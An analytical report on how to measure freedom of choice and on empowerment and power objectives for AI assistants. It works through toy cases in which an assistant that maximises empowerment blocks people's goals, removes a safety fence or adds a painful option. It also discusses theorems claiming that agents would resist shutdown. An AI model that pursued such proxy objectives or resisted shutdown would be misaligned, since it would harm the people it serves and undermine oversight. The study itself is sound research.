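The two parts have the same mathematical form, but option value requires knowledge of what people may want, while access value requires a judgement about what they should be able to do. Sher shows that the combined measure ranks menus the way a hypothetical person would if their possible tastes included some that Ann will never have. The measure therefore protects Ann by adding tastes to her list, and someone has to choose which ones.

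### Preferences a reasonable person might have

In another group of rules, that choice is explicit. Jones and Sugden's *Evaluating choice* (1982) took an early version of this approach, and Pattanaik and Xu's *On Preference and Freedom* (1998) developed it by considering all the preference orderings a reasonable person might have. An option can then matter to Ann's freedom because a reasonable person might want it, even if Ann doesn't.

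One of Pattanaik and Xu's rules compares menus A and B by counting only some of their options. An option in A counts if at least one reasonable ordering ranks it best in A and at least one would rank it best if it were added to B. Options in B count under the same conditions with the menus swapped. By this rule, the menu with the higher count offers more freedom.

The second test deals with Sen's objection. Suppose reasonable travellers disagree about which of three excellent services is best and which of three dreadful ones is least bad. All six pass the first test, so that test alone would give a 3–3 tie. But no reasonable traveller would take a dreadful service if an excellent one were available, so the second test makes the score 3–0. The no-choice axiom holds only in part. {train} and {ferry} tie if reasonable people disagree about which is better, but {train} beats {bus with no brakes}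 1–0.

This approach doesn't automatically deal with trivial additions. If every reasonable traveller is indifferent between a red bus and a blue bus, both are best in {red bus, blue bus}, so the rule counts them as two options.

In *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010, first written in the early 1990s), Foster proposes a way to rank sets of options without counting. Set A has at least as much *effective freedom* as set B if, for every possible preference ordering, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. With the two tastes in the table above, {train, ferry} ranks above {train, red bus} because it is as good for a traveller in a hurry and better for one at leisure. This result doesn't depend on how likely each taste is or what scale we use for its values.

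Effective freedom leaves many pairs of menus unranked. It cannot rank {train} against {red bus}, for example, because a traveller in a hurry prefers the train and one at leisure prefers the bus. The three services make seven menus and 21 pairs of menus, and effective freedom ranks 15 of those pairs. In 12 of the 15, one menu contains the other, so taking preferences into account adds only three. If every preference ordering is possible, effective freedom ranks only the pairs in which one menu contains the other. The ranking is complete if only one ordering is possible, and it is then the same as the indirect utility rule.

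Foster also suggests a way to fill the gaps. A menu *covers* an option if, under every possible ordering, the menu includes something at least as good as that option. The menu {train, ferry} covers all three services, while {train, red bus} covers only two. Ranking menus by how many options they cover gives the indirect utility rule when there is one ordering and the cardinality rule when all orderings are possible. Counting options therefore amounts to treating every preference as possible, including a preference for the bus with no brakes over the train.

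But when we count covered options, the result again depends on which services we list as possible. {train} and {ferry} each cover only themselves and tie at 1. If we add ten imaginary slow trains to the list, each worth 5 to a traveller in a hurry and 3 to one at leisure, {train} covers all ten and scores 11, while {ferry} still scores 1, although no new service is running.

### Essential options

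In 1996, Clemens Puppe called an option *essential* in a menu if removing it would reduce the person's freedom. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, compare two menus by pooling their options, finding which are essential in the pool, and ranking the menus by how many of these each contains. This ranking is the same as the cardinality rule if every option is always essential, and the same as the indirect utility rule if every menu has exactly one essential option.

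We can't use the definition to work out which options are essential, because we would already need to know when freedom has fallen. Puppe and Xu show that reasonable preferences can fill this gap, by counting an option as essential when at least one reasonable ordering ranks it best.

This can make the ranking go round in a circle. Suppose there are three slow trains, one with a dining car, one with a quiet carriage and one with large windows. A fast train has all three features, so every reasonable traveller prefers it to any of the slow ones. There are also two ferries, each of which some travellers like best and others like least. Puppe and Xu's own example has the same structure:

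- {three slow trains} beats {two ferries} by 3–2, because each of the five is somebody's favourite.
- {two ferries} beats {fast train} by 2–1, for the same reason.
- {fast train} beats {three slow trains} by 1–0, because nobody would take a slow train when the fast one is available.

Each of the three menus offers more freedom than one of the others and less than the remaining one, so a planner who wants to provide the most freedom has no best menu to choose. Pattanaik and Xu's rule with two tests gives the same three scores and the same cycle.

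Puppe and Xu prove that their ranking is transitive only if the options can be sorted into ranked tiers so that the essential options in any menu are exactly those in its highest tier. The trains and ferries can't be sorted this way, because the ferries would have to share a tier with both the fast train and the slow trains, but the fast train has to be above the slow ones.

The single ordering doesn't have to be the person's own preference. If every possible ordering is reasonable, for instance, all the options share one tier and the ranking is the plain count. But reasonable people usually agree about some comparisons and disagree about others, in which case such tiers may not exist. Puppe and Xu say their results have an "impossibility flavor" and suggest that ranking freedom requires more information.

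### Whose preferences?

All these rules need a person's preferences or a list of possible ones. Normative economics usually takes them from the person concerned. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, describes the convention of treating people's preferences as their own standard of value. This avoids having an official decide what people should want, but it makes their freedom depend on their tastes, including adaptive ones. If the train line closes after a villager has given up wanting the train, the indirect utility rule shows no loss. Arrow's formula shows one only if it gives some probability to the villager wanting the train again.

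Reasonable preferences avoid this result because the villager could reasonably have wanted the train. But somebody has to list the reasonable preferences, and a small change to the list can change the count a great deal. If the list includes the preference of one stunt driver who would enjoy the bus with no brakes, Pattanaik and Xu's rule can count that bus as a full option. Arrow's formula is less sensitive, since it would multiply the stunt driver's enjoyment by a tiny probability. But it gives just as little weight to a religion that hardly anyone is likely to adopt. To ignore the stunt driver and still protect the believer, we have to judge that one preference matters more than the other.

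One interpretation that Puppe and Xu mention uses the preferences of everyone in society, which seems to avoid giving anyone this power. This helps when only a few people have adapted their preferences to their circumstances, but not when a whole society has. In one version of Foster's example, Jill can't become an engineer because her society considers the work unsuitable for women. If everyone there, including Jill, has come to prefer other occupations for women, no preference on the list would reflect her loss. Measures of power that average over a list of possible goals face a similar choice about what to include.

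### Measuring diversity and value together

A more recent proposal tries to avoid choosing between a person's own preferences and a list of reasonable ones. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of well-being, such as nourishment and mobility. A person's *capability set* contains all the combinations they can achieve. Its measure covers these combinations and everything that is no better than one of them on any dimension. If D(A) is this whole region, the measure is

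Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over D(A)

Here v is the value the person gives each combination, and the function φ expresses how the person weighs high values against low ones.

Their main example has two unnamed dimensions, which we can call speed and comfort, and v is the sum of the two scores. Village A has a single service that scores 10 for speed and 3 for comfort. Its region is a rectangle with an area of 30 and an average value of 6.5, so if φ(v) = v, the measure is 195. The table compares it with two other villages:

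| Village | Services (speed, comfort) | Value of best option | φ = √v | φ = v | φ = v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 3) | 13 | 74.0 | 195 | 1,540 |
| B | eight, from (1, 8) to (8, 1) | 9 | 84.0 | 204 | 1,302 |
| C | (2, 10) and (5, 5) | 12 | 83.5 | 210 | 1,476 |

The village with the best single option ranks first if φ squares the values, and the one with many moderately good options ranks first if φ takes their square roots. If φ is constant, the measure does not depend on preferences and is proportional to the area of the region.

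This partly resolves the dilemma. If a bus with no brakes is worse than a good bus on every dimension, it lies inside the good bus's region and adds nothing, so nobody has to decide whether preferring it would be reasonable. When one option is faster and another more comfortable, the person's own values determine the trade-off.

The measure also gives some protection against adaptation. Suppose a village has a fast service that scores (10, 3) for speed and comfort and a comfortable one that scores (2, 10), and the fast one closes. With φ(v) = v, a villager who values speed and comfort equally loses 60% of the measure. One who has learned to give speed a tenth of the weight of comfort still loses 33%, although the indirect utility rule would show no loss. Adaptation reduces the measured loss but can't remove it, because φ is positive almost everywhere, so any real reduction in the region lowers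 the measure.

The measure still has drawbacks. If a single service scored 9 on both dimensions, a village with nothing else would get 729 with φ(v) = v, far more than the village with eight services. Someone who thinks having a choice matters in itself would find this hard to accept. A service that scores 0 for comfort adds nothing, however fast it is, because its region has no area.

Fayard and colleagues leave the question of how to find out a person's φ to future work, although φ determines which village ranks first in their example. They also assume that the dimensions include everything relevant to the person's welfare, so someone still has to decide which dimensions to include. If none reflects religious life, a ban on worship leaves the measure unchanged.

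## Does empowerment credit worthless and harmful states?

Every attempt to fix option counting by using preferences requires someone to judge which options are worth having. The formula for empowerment includes no such judgement. Any new outcome a person can reliably bring about raises the score, even if it is useless or fatal. The size of the increase depends on whether the outcome replaces the person's other options or adds to them.

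### Switches that serve no purpose

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove that an assistant maximising a person's empowerment can put everything the person wants out of reach. Their example has a hub, several rooms and a board of m on-off switches. The person starts in the hub with one of N possible goals. Each goal is to enter a particular room, and none involves the switches. At every step, the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. The assistant either connects the switches, which keeps the rooms shut, or opens the rooms, which leaves the switches disconnected.

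Suppose there are 4 goals, 7 switches and 3 steps. Nothing is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable histories.

If the assistant connects the switches, at each step either one of the seven switches flips or nothing changes because the person waited or tried a shut door. With eight possible outcomes per step, three steps give 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits.

If the assistant opens the rooms, the person can enter any of the four at the first, second or third step, and then stays there. That makes 12 histories, plus one in which the person never enters a room, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

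| | Switches connected | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable histories | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment over histories | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Distinguishable final states | 64 | 5 |
| Empowerment over final states | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Chance of reaching the goal | 0 | 1 |

The assistant that maximises empowerment therefore connects the switches, and the person never reaches a goal. The rows on final states use the 2005 definition, which does not take into account when things happened, so they show that the result does not come from counting the same room three times.

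In general, the switches score T log₂(m + 1) over T steps and the rooms score log₂(NT + 1). More switches raise only the first score, and more steps raise it much faster than the second. Over ten steps, the seven switches are worth 30 bits and the rooms 5.4, so the gap has no upper limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the switches win at every horizon if there are more of them than there are goals:

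(m + 1)ᵀ ≥ (N + 2)ᵀ ≥ 1 + T(N + 1) > NT + 1

Often far fewer are enough. With four goals and three steps, two switches already give 27 histories against 13.

The paper's explanation is that people's goals are few and coarse compared with the world. We care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust is. Someone pursuing one of four goals can use at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence, even if they find a way to signal the goal with the switches. An assistant that maximises capacity keeps adding influence beyond what the person can use.

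The example depends on the assistant having to choose between connecting the switches and opening the rooms. If it could do both, it would, because that gives the most histories. But assistants usually have limited time and money, so helping with one thing often means not helping with another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compare scores at a single starting state, and note that a real assistant would add up scores over the states it visits, which can change the result. Here, adding them up would probably widen the gap, because a person who has entered a room can do nothing further and has an empowerment of 0, while a person at the switchboard keeps all their influence.

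Advocates of empowerment already knew that it could reward useless influence. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum post that recommends human empowerment as an aim for AI, Cannell (2022) warns about measuring the effect of an agent's actions on what it observes. In a world made of text, a command that repeats whatever the agent types would score close to the maximum, and in a three-dimensional world a mirror would score highly. Cannell proposes measuring the effect on the state of the world instead. This solves the problem with the mirror but not the one with the switches, which are part of the world.

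A simple count of histories would also choose the switchboard, by 512 to 13, so this fault carries over from counting. It resembles Charles Taylor's complaint that counting prevented acts makes traffic lights look worse than a ban on worship. The size of the fault depends on whether a worthless option is an alternative to the useful ones or can be combined with each of them. An alternative gets less credit when there are more useful options. A dreadful fourth service adds 0.42 bits for a traveller who has three reliable ones, but a dreadful 101st adds only 0.014 bits for one who has a hundred. A lamp in the waiting room that the traveller can leave on or off before boarding gives each service two versions, so it adds exactly 1 bit however many services there are.

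### A fence at the edge of a cliff

In an example made up for this report, a walker on a clifftop path can reliably reach either the village or the beach, and a fence keeps people away from the edge. These two end states give the walker 1 bit of empowerment. If an assistant takes the fence down, the walker can also end up dead at the foot of the cliff, and this third end state raises empowerment to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the walker could already reach a hundred places, removing the fence would add log₂(101/100), or about 0.014 bits.

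Measured as an effective number of options, the increase is exactly 1 in both cases, the same as for a reliable ferry.

This seems to conflict with a well-known advantage of empowerment. Salge and colleagues say that maximising it gives an agent "a natural drive for death aversion", because a dead agent has no empowerment. Cannell similarly writes that an agent about to die has almost none.

These claims are consistent because they are about different states. Being dead scores 0 because nothing the agent does makes any difference, while a living agent scores more if it is able to die, because it can reach one more outcome. An agent that maximises its own empowerment would prefer the unfenced path, at 1.58 bits, to the fenced one, at 1 bit. It would then stay at the top, because the foot of the cliff scores 0.

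The first claim gives much less protection to a person whom an assistant is trying to empower than to an agent that chooses its own actions by their empowerment. The assistant takes the fence down, but the person decides what to do next, and people don't choose their actions by calculating empowerment. With three end states, the formula reaches its maximum when the walker jumps one time in three, but this is not a prediction of how often the walker will jump.

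### Harms that leave a person able to act

A fall ends all further action, but many other harms, most clearly pain, leave people able to do everything they could do before. Someone in constant pain who can still reach a hundred places has the same 6.64 bits of empowerment as someone who feels well and can reach as many. If the pain comes and goes at random and does not affect what the person can do, it cancels out of the formula, as the weather does.

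Salge and colleagues treat pain as another motivation of the same kind as empowerment. An animal that gets burned moves away because it feels pain, not because it has worked out how the fire affects its chances of survival. Pain therefore acts as a stand-in for survival, and they hope that empowerment can also stand in for an organism's prospects. An animal with both would be well equipped, but measuring its empowerment does not measure its pain.

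Suppose an assistant gives the walker a wristband. Pressing it once starts a painful shock, and pressing it again stops the shock. The walker can arrive at each place with or without the pain, so the wristband doubles the number of end states, just as the lamp does.

| Change | Two other end states | A hundred other end states |
|---|---|---|
| Taking down the fence | +0.58 bits | +0.014 bits |
| Giving the walker the wristband | +1 bit | +1 bit |
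| Constant pain the walker can't control | 0 | 0 |

For a walker with a hundred places to go, the wristband gets about seventy times as much credit as the cliff. The cliff is worse and gets less credit, but only because death rules out everything else.

Empowerment does not measure feelings, which is sometimes an advantage. Sen's disabled man was contented through resignation, but his empowerment score would still be low because he could do so little. The drawback is that suffering affects the score only when it reduces control. A migraine that keeps the walker in bed lowers the score, but grief or humiliation may not change it.

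### When a harmful option should count

To answer some questions about power, we need a measure that counts harmful outcomes. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies a person who relies more and more on an AI that can only give advice. The relevant question about the person is what they can still secure, while for the AI it is how far it could move the world from where it would otherwise go. The AI's ability to destroy things rightly counts towards that. Similarly, a measure of how dangerous the walker is to other people on the path should give a higher score if the walker can push somebody off the edge.

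Oberman therefore uses separate measures for the person and the AI. Empowerment fails one of Oberman's four conditions for measures of power, that subtracting scores should give the amount a person has lost. When the assistant in the switchboard example shuts the rooms and connects the switches, the person loses every goal, but subtracting the scores gives a gain of 5.3 bits.

Oberman also describes a way to compare situations without choosing a measure of power. One situation gives a person at least as much power as another if it allows every future the other allows, as with Foster's effective freedom when every preference is possible. If the walker never slips, the unfenced path passes this test, because the walker can still do everything that was possible with the fence. So any measure consistent with the test, including one based on preferences, cannot show a loss of power when the fence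 is removed.

Unlike other measures, empowerment always gives the cliff some credit. Arrow's formula, for example, gives it none unless the walker might want to jump. The test doesn't rank the two switchboard arrangements, since each allows futures that the other rules out, so the preference for the switches comes entirely from the empowerment formula.

### Looking further ahead

One reply is that harmful states matter less over longer horizons. On the endless grid that Klyubin and colleagues used, an agent can reach 5 cells in one step, 61 in five and 221 in ten. If all deaths count as a single extra end state, the ability to die adds 0.26 bits of empowerment over one step, 0.023 over five and 0.007 over ten.

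This works only if the number of other end states keeps growing. In a world with a hundred places, the credit for the cliff never falls below 0.014 bits. An assistant that simply maximises empowerment will also take a small gain when there is no trade-off, so it will still remove a fence in that case.

The reply can fail completely if the measure counts histories, as closed-loop versions do. Suppose the walker has two safe moves at every step and can also jump at any step. There are 2ⁿ safe histories of n steps. Removing the fence adds 2ⁿ − 1 histories that end in a fall, because falls at different steps count as different histories. The cliff then adds 0.58 bits for n = 1, 0.81 for n = 2 and 0.91 for n = 3. Its contribution approaches a full bit as n grows, even though its share of the total score shrinks.

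With a longer horizon, the wristband is still worth 1 bit, and the switchboard case gets worse. At best, this reply covers harms that stop the agent from acting and that the measure treats as one state.

### Allowing for accidents

The fence exists because people fall by accident, which the example has so far ignored. Suppose that a walker on the unfenced path slips over the edge with probability p wherever they are heading, and can also jump on purpose. With k other destinations, and as long as the risk is not too high, empowerment is

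log₂(1 + k × 2^(−h(p)/(1−p)))

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. With a hundred destinations, taking down the fence lowers the score once the risk of slipping exceeds about 0.13%. But with two destinations, the risk has to reach about 23%. Even if one walk in five ended in a fatal accident, the unfenced path would score 1.05 bits and the fenced one 1 bit.

These figures ignore the fact that a dead walker has no empowerment on any later day. An assistant that cares about the future would add up the walker's empowerment over time. Let E be the daily score with the fence and E′ the slightly higher score without it, and suppose that each day counts γ times as much as the day before. If p is the chance of going over the edge each day, the fenced path is worth E/(1 − γ) in total, and the unfenced path is worth E′/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Leaving aside the effect of slips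 on the daily score, the fence is better if

γp/(1 − γ) > (E′ − E)/E

With γ = 0.99 and two destinations, the fence is worth keeping if the daily risk exceeds about 1 in 170. With a hundred destinations, a daily risk of 1 in 46,000 is enough to justify keeping it, because the walker has more to lose and gains less from the extra option.

This is the most convincing reply for harms that end or limit action. The same reasoning supports gates at the top of stairs, shielded electrical sockets and some limits on dangerous drugs, since death, disability and addiction all reduce what people can do later. It also brings empowerment closer to human behavior. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, describes our innate fear of heights as part of an approximation to a drive for empowerment, because falling off a cliff is disempowering. But Byrnes doubts that this description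 explains much, since one could equally call the fear an approximation to reproductive fitness. He also warns that approximations tend to diverge from what they approximate in new environments.

The reply depends on information that is not in the empowerment formula. To predict how likely the walker is to slip or jump off the edge, the assistant needs a model of how the walker actually behaves.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, models an assistant that could give people the means to harm themselves. Having these means increases a person's power at first, partly because the paper's measure of power requires every state of the world, including bad ones, to belong to at least one possible goal. But using them reduces the person's power later.

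Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that cares about future power to give a person the means to harm themselves only if it believes they will most probably not come to harm. They expect it to be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others, because their objective gives extra weight to people with little power. They present these as hypotheses, without a formal analysis.

Their conclusion is reasonable for many ordinary things. Kitchen knives, cars and medicines can kill their owners, but most of us would still want an assistant to let people have them. But by this reasoning, self-harm is bad only because it reduces later power. Someone who used the wristband every day and kept all their abilities would lose nothing by this standard, so the assistant would have no reason to withhold it.

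### Empowerment as a tie-breaker

Salge and colleagues say that keeping one's options open is preferable "everything else being equal". On this reading, empowerment only decides between actions that are equally good in other respects, much as the number of options does in the quality-first rule. An assistant would first ask whether taking down the fence or handing over the wristband would make anyone worse off, and if so, it would disregard the effect on empowerment.

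This could cover every harm discussed so far, including pain, and would also stop the assistant from shutting the rooms. But it relies on a different objective, which has to account for pain and specify which goals matter. The words "everything else being equal", like Carter's defence of counting, do not prevent these harms when the measure is the only aim.

### The dispute over empowering people

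Cannell argues that empowerment could be nearly all that a safe AI needs to aim for. People's ultimate goals differ, but staying alive and gaining health, knowledge and wealth help with almost all of them. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. If long-term plans for most goals begin the same way, an AI could help people without a detailed model of their values. One objection is that maximising any stand-in for our values will eventually go wrong. Cannell replies that plans for maximising empowerment, unlike those for any other stand-in, converge with plans for nearly all reasonable goals.

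The switchboard example shows a gap in this argument. Money and health are useful for most goals and the switches are useful for none, but all of them add to channel capacity. Even if Cannell is right that nearly every goal requires power, an AI that maximises channel capacity might not provide the kind of power people need.

In a comment on the post, Byrnes objects that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. An AI that cared only about our empowerment would therefore want different things for us than we do, and might want us to accumulate resources and never spend them. Byrnes adds that an AI could leave a person more empowered from Tuesday onwards either by spending Monday gathering resources for them or by spending it brainwashing them to be more power-hungry, and does not see how the formula would distinguish between the two.

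Cannell accepts that an emphasis on the long term favours saving over spending. He suggests adjusting how much weight the AI gives to the future, or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He also thinks an AI more capable than people would find it easier to create wealth for them than to brainwash them into creating it. The mixed approach could deal with pain, which the arguments from horizon and accidents leave out, but the AI would still need a fairly good model of human values, at least for the short term. The claim about brainwashing depends on efficiency, so it would not hold if brainwashing were easier.

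Stephen Zhao, who had considered a research project on human empowerment, objects that people don't always want as much of it as possible. Tourists take submarine trips deep in the ocean, and environmentalists volunteer to be tied to trees. These people want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even though this limits what they can do for a while. The rooms in the switchboard example are similar, since reaching a goal leaves the person with no further influence. Zhao also points out that no cut-off for the horizon is obviously right. If it is too short, the AI will be short-sighted, and if it is too long, the AI will never let anyone spend their money. Cannell answers that many such choices exchange one kind of empowerment for another. For example, a submarine trip costs money but gives the tourist knowledge and a good story. He accepts that some choices do not, such as an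 expensive meal eaten alone.

The sharpest disagreement is about suicide. Zhao's strongest example, which another commenter had raised first, is an AI that stops a person who wants to die from dying. Cannell accepts that an AI devoted to human empowerment would do this, and counts it in the proposal's favour. He thinks an AI that fully shared our values would prevent suicide too, because nearly everyone who wants to die would rather live without their suffering. Zhao replies that euthanasia is legal in several countries, and believes it is sometimes the moral choice.

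Both assume that empowerment counts against letting the person die. That is true of an assistant that values future empowerment, but an assistant that maximises only present empowerment would make sure the person was able to die. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would tend to give the means of dying to people who were unlikely to use them and withhold them from people who wanted to die. None of these assistants would consider whether the person had a good reason for wanting to die.

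## Does adding goals to empowerment remove the problem?

Because the formula for empowerment contains no goals, an assistant that maximises empowerment can connect a board of useless switches and keep a person out of every room they want to enter. Several researchers have proposed measures that do contain goals. The results depend on which goals are included, and some natural choices reintroduce the same faults.

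### Counting the goals a person could attain

The measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* adds up possible goals. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the traveller is on the train. The assistant does not need to know which goal the person has. For each possible goal g, it estimates the person's *goal-attainment capability* C(g), the probability that they would reach g if they pursued it. Each step of delay multiplies this probability by a number slightly below 1, and a goal that the person already meets has a capability of 1. The person's power is

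I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms:

- *Neutrality*: only the capabilities matter, not which goal each one belongs to.
- *Monotonicity*: a higher capability for any goal means more power.
- *Independence*: if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, how attainable it is doesn't affect which situation gives more power.
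- *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing.
- *Reliability*: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- *Delay*: discounting all capabilities alike doesn't change the order of situations.
- *Additivity*: power over two unrelated activities is the sum of the power over each.

Some of these have the same effect as the axioms of the counting theorem. Independence makes the goals' contributions add up, as it did for options. Neutrality makes equally attainable goals contribute equally, as the no-choice axiom did for options.

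Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If all k are equally likely whatever the person does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They interpret the second case as nature having all the power, so they think its score should be −log₂ k, which requires ζ = 2.

The ticket office example shows how this differs from empowerment. The two goals are to be on the train and to be on the red bus. Travellers ask for the vehicle they want, and the figures exclude delay.

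| Situation | Empowerment in bits | Power in bits, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk always right | 1 | 1 |
| Clerk right nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Clerk right six times in ten | 0.03 | −0.47 |
| Only a reliable train | 0 | 0 |
| Clerk tosses a coin | 0 | −1 |

Empowerment gives the last two travellers the same score, while the goal-based measure scores a certain train higher than a coin toss. It also scores the certain train higher than a clerk who is right only six times in ten, although the traveller with the clerk has some control and the one with the certain train has none.

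The new measure also corrects a fault of empowerment, which did not increase with the extra request that doubled a traveller's chance of getting the ferry. With each vehicle as a goal, that request raises power from 0.37 to 0.40 bits.

### How the count comes back

Suppose each goal is a single end state, and a person can reach k of them for certain. Then each of these goals has a capability of 1, the sum is k, and power is log₂ k, which again depends only on the number of end states the person can reach.

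Heitzig and Potham also require *coverage*, meaning that every state must belong to at least one possible goal. The person's starting state therefore belongs to a goal that the person already meets. If the k end states are one step away and each step multiplies capability by γ, power becomes log₂(1 + γ^ζ k), which still ranks situations by k.

Together, coverage and neutrality mean that worthless and harmful states can count again. Coverage forbids leaving a state off the list of goals just because nobody would want it, and neutrality requires every goal on the list to count equally. If a night in a police cell and a train journey are separate goals, a traveller who can be sure only of the cell has as much power as one who can be sure only of the train.

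But coverage allows several states to share a goal, and how the states are grouped can determine the result. The table applies the formula to the switchboard example with four rooms, seven switches and three steps. Here a goal describes the situation after the third step, and the figures again ignore delay.

| Possible goals | Switches connected | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| The four rooms (breaks coverage) | minus infinity | 2 bits |
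| The four rooms, and "anything else" | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Every end state separately | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |

With either of the first two lists, the assistant opens the rooms. With the third, it connects the switches, and the scores are the same as for empowerment over end states. Adding goals therefore solves the problem only if someone has already decided not to count the 64 switch patterns as 64 different goals.

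The clifftop path gives a similar result. If the village, the beach and the foot of the cliff are three separate goals, taking down the fence raises the walker's power from 1 bit to 1.58. Accidents reduce the gain, but less than they do for empowerment. With two destinations, the risk of slipping has to reach about 29% before the fence is worth keeping, compared with 23% for empowerment. With a hundred destinations, the thresholds are 0.5% and 0.13%. These figures leave out the later power a walker loses by dying.

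Grouping the harmful state with harmless ones can be worse. If the goals are "the village or the foot of the cliff" and "the beach or the foot of the cliff", removing the fence doesn't increase the walker's power. But a walker who falls on the way to the beach has still reached the goal, so the score for a single walk never drops, however dangerous the path becomes.

### From attaining goals to revealing them

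*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* connects the two measures in its title through a third, *goal revelation*. An observer starts out thinking a person is equally likely to have any one of N goals, then watches what happens. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting history, which is the average number of bits the observer learns about the goal. It is at most log₂ N.

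Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities:

floor set by power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions ≤ empowerment

The first inequality holds because a person who usually attains their goal gives it away. The observer can guess that the person wanted whatever they attained, provided that no history satisfies two goals. The guess is wrong with a probability of at most e = 1 − 2ᴵ/N. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this error rate into a minimum amount of information:

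floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

This applies when e is at most the error rate of random guessing. For larger e, the floor is 0. The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The third holds because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of acting, and pursuing goals is one of them.

Suppose a clerk issues the right ticket nine times in ten and otherwise closes the window. With two equally likely goals, the observer learns the traveller's goal nine times in ten, so revelation is 0.9 bits. With ζ = 1, which the proof allows, the floor is 0.53 bits.

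None of the inequalities holds in reverse. The switchboard has high empowerment and no revelation. Revelation can also be high when nobody gets what they want. If the clerk starts giving bus tickets to everyone who asks for the train, and vice versa, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits. But if travellers keep asking for what they want, only the measure based on attaining goals changes, with the capability for each goal falling from 0.9 to 0.

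Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used their 50,000 random tables as the states of 1,000 environments, 50 per environment, to see how far the measures differ in ordinary cases. Each of the five outcomes was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to attain their goal. The observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal and learned 0.50 on average. Another 1.69 bits remained unknown because outcomes were unpredictable, and the last 0.14 because two goals sometimes had the same best action.

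Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments. Revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%, as did revelation and power, because the floor rises with power. Picking at random from 50 states would give agreement only 2% of the time, so the coin flip that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use for comparison is too high a baseline. The disagreements were also mostly small. On average, the state with the most revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

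Empowerment was therefore a fairly good stand-in for revelation in these environments, but adding goals had little to correct there because the environments included neither of the failures just described. Every outcome was a goal, so there was nothing like the switches, and no outcomes were swapped.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a lower bound on revelation for goals that overlap. A company could calculate it from records of how people use an AI system, using the rate at which people attain the goal they pursue and the average number of goals each interaction satisfies. With four goals, a 90% success rate and one goal satisfied per interaction, the bound is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. The researchers recommend using the bound to monitor a system and warn against training the system to raise it. A system that always blocked the goal a person pursued and satisfied one of the other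 three would still get a bound of 0.42 bits.

### Averaging over many rewards

Another approach gives each possible goal a numerical value for every state. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure called POWER, as part of an argument that AI agents with most goals would resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the definition as

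POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state, and V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

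If the agent chooses one of several end states and stays there, POWER reduces to the reward of the best one, averaged over reward functions. This is Arrow's formula for valuing a menu under uncertain tastes, with reward functions in place of tastes. As with Arrow's formula, adding a bus with no brakes to the options can leave POWER unchanged.

The result depends on the *prior*, the probabilities assumed for the reward functions. Suppose each end state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. The best of k rewards then averages k/(k + 1), so a menu with one option scores 1/2, a menu with two scores 2/3 and a menu with three scores 3/4. This ranks menus by their number of options, so adding the foot of a cliff to a menu raises its score as much as adding a ferry.

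A prior that distinguishes between states avoids this, but it can score one option above a choice of two. If the train is certain to be worth 10, while a bus and a ferry are each worth something between 0 and 1, {train} has a POWER of 10 and {bus, ferry} has 2/3. Oberman objects that POWER confuses control with luck, since a state that brings high rewards whatever the agent does gets a high score. Oberman also objects that POWER depends on a prior, which critics have identified as the source of the conclusions in the theorems about power-seeking.

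The main theorem is meant not to depend on a single prior. Suppose state A offers all the options of state B, possibly under different labels. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any prior, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states give A more POWER as give B more. They also prove a related theorem, that moving towards more options tends to be optimal in the same sense. The shutdown state leads only to itself, so most reassignments favour staying on.

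Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but never leave them. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reassignments favour entering Dreamland. If agents would go there, we could easily make them safe. If they would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what they would do. Similarly, the number of buses is a poor guide to what a traveller would do if a thousand of them differed only slightly in colour.

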